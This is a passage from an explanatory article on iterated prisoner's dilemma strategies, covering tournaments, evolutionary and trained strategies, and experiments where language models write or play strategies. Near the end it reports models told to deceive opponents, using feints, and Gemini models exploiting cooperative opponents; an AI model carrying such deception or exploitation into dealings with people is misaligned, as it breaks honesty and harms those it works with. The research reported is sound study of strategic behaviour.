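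Tournaments also show that beating an opponent is not the same as earning a lot. In *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) entered several zero-determinant strategies in competitions with dozens of others. Most of these did badly, but one equalizer did fairly well.

Selection can favour generous strategies, however. Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that they succeed in finite populations, even against opponents with longer memories. Nowak and Sigmund had already found something similar in simulations, reporting the success of GTFT in 1992, twenty years before Press and Dyson's paper. GTFT is a zero-determinant strategy in the donation game, but not exactly one with the payoffs Nowak and Sigmund used.

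So the strategies appeared in simulations, but researchers had little reason to notice what they had in common. A simulation usually records each player's average payoff and how common each strategy is. To notice the fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs, someone would have had to pair one strategy with many opponents and plot the payoffs against each other. Even mathematicians had seen only part of the pattern. Maarten Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described equalizers in 1997, fifteen years before Press and Dyson found the whole family. Extortion strategies were even harder to notice in simulations, because selection kept them from becoming established.

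### Training against a fixed field

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, returned to Axelrod's first approach with many more opponents. They trained strategies, including lookup tables, automata and small neural networks, against more than 170 others from the Axelrod library, a public collection of programs for the game. Some training used evolutionary algorithms, and some used particle swarms, in which many candidate solutions move through the search space, drawn towards the best ones found so far.

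The tournament that followed had 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, and it was repeated 50,000 times. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores had all come from training. The best was a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. It has 64 entries, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible tables. The table uses the opponent's first two moves throughout the match, which can help the player identify the opponent.

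This winner averaged 2.96 points per round, just below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, but it outscored its opponent in only about 48 of 175 matches. ALLD outscored its opponent in about 162 matches and an extortioner in about 151, yet neither was among the 15 highest scorers. Unlike the best strategies in Axelrod's experiment, the top trained strategies never defected first. When 5% of moves were mistakes, a strategy that people had designed for such conditions came first.

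The search is much easier because the opponents never change and a cooperative candidate has cooperative partners from the start. The tournament therefore doesn't test whether a strategy can spread while rare, or whether it still does well after others copy it. Harper and colleagues also trained the strategies against a subset of the tournament opponents, so the results don't show how well the strategies would do against unfamiliar ones.

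A companion study, *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), put 164 strategies through a Moran process, one pair at a time. Several of the trained strategies with longer memories were good at invading, and no memory-one strategy was among the top five in populations of more than three. When the researchers trained lookup tables and automata for success in this process instead of for points, some learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let them recognise copies of themselves and cooperate with them. Training memory-one strategies for the same purpose usually produced the already known grim strategy (1, 0, 0, 0).

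Mathieu and Delahaye tested every deterministic strategy with a given amount of memory instead of using evolutionary search. They wrote that evolutionary algorithms "never reveal any new robust strategy". There are 1,024 strategies that respond to the player's own last move and the opponent's last two. They called the winner of this group winner12. It cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays like WSLS, except that it keeps defecting after the opponent defects twice in a row.

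Winner12 loses only two rounds to ALLD, whereas WSLS keeps going back to cooperating. But the change also removes WSLS's ability to recover from mistakes, which didn't matter in a competition without them. After one accidental defection, two winner12 players never return to steady cooperation by themselves. They both defect in every second round and take turns cooperating in the others.

Harper and colleagues report that evolutionary search also found winner12, within ten generations of training, which contradicts Mathieu and Delahaye's sweeping claim. Testing every strategy soon becomes impractical as memory grows. With two moves of memory for each player, there are 262,144 strategies, while Mathieu and Delahaye's software could handle about 6,000 at once.

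*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments with varying conditions. It found that strategies that did very well in one setting often struggled against more varied opponents, and no single strategy won everywhere. Successful strategies tended to return cooperation, adapt to their surroundings, and be clever and slightly envious, meaning that they put a little weight on outscoring the opponent. The finding about envy contradicts Axelrod's advice to avoid it.

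### Strategies written by language models

Random mutation changes a gene without regard to what the gene does. A language model can write a whole strategy at once, and its training data probably includes descriptions of TFT and many other strategies. Willis and colleagues (2025) asked two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe strategies in words and then turned the descriptions into Python programs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

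Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. The first kind described the game directly, the second disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third instructed the model to criticise and rewrite its first answer. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The programs then supplied the moves in a Moran process with 12 players. Each player had an attitude and used a randomly chosen program with that attitude in each match. The process ended when all 12 players had the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive when models received the direct prompt. In the last column, players made the wrong move 10% of the time.

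| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 67% | 67% |

When players made no mistakes, selection worked against aggression in nearly every case. When all attitudes also started equal, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of new model and prompt, and neutral players won slightly more often in the other two. The difference between cooperative and neutral players means little for some models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral programs cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds, so chance largely decided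 which of them took over. When players made mistakes, the results for most models were close to what chance alone would produce.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned 1.00 per round against one another, while its cooperative programs earned 1.89 against them. A single cooperative player among aggressive ones therefore had an advantage from the start and didn't have to cross the fitness valley that TFT faces among defectors. The same was true of the other three new models with the direct prompt, although the advantage was tiny for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the aggressive programs evidently responded to cooperation, which made them easier to displace than ALLD.

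Asking a model to revise its programs could change the outcome a lot. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, revision raised the share of aggressive outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12% to 59%. Its revised aggressive programs earned almost as much as its cooperative ones. For GPT-5.4 Mini, revision raised the share of cooperative outcomes from 53% to 70% when all attitudes started in equal numbers. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. That study used a different form of selection, so it isn't clear whether population size explains the difference.

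In these experiments, the model makes the large, informed changes before evolution begins, and selection only chooses among the results. Selection acts on groups of 25 programs with the same attitude, so an especially good program can't spread separately from the other 24. The outcomes also don't show whether any program is new. A program can have unfamiliar code and still play exactly like TFT, or combine TFT's replies with a grim punishment and an opening test. Researchers could check by comparing each program's play with that of the strategies in the Axelrod library, for instance by using Ashlock's fingerprints.

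In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose each move instead of writing programs. Two copies of each model competed with two copies of each of ten classic strategies, and the higher scorers became more common over five phases. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated even when this greatly lowered their scores. The models nearly always survived. These tournaments compare ways of playing, but successful models had no written strategy to pass on and mutate.

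Programs that can read one another's code differ from the strategies discussed so far because they can respond to that code as well as to past moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that receives the opponent's program as input. A program could, for example, cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to one that defects, even in a one-round game. Theorists had worked out this idea long before language models could write the programs.

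Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategic code by having them predict whether each of 239 programs from the Axelrod library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. Models like this can therefore often predict what a change to a program will do before selection acts on it.

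In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote a program for each player and then rewrote it nine times, each time with access to the opponent's previous code. Some players were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The honest players mostly wrote defences against exploitation and did most of the direct imitation of opponents. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents.

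The researchers used both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take each other's. They note that strategies like TFT are common in the models' training data, whereas the Coin Game requires new ways of coordinating movements. The kinds of tactics were still similar in both games. This suggests that the model could apply familiar ideas, such as imitation and defence, in a game where it had to work out new moves.
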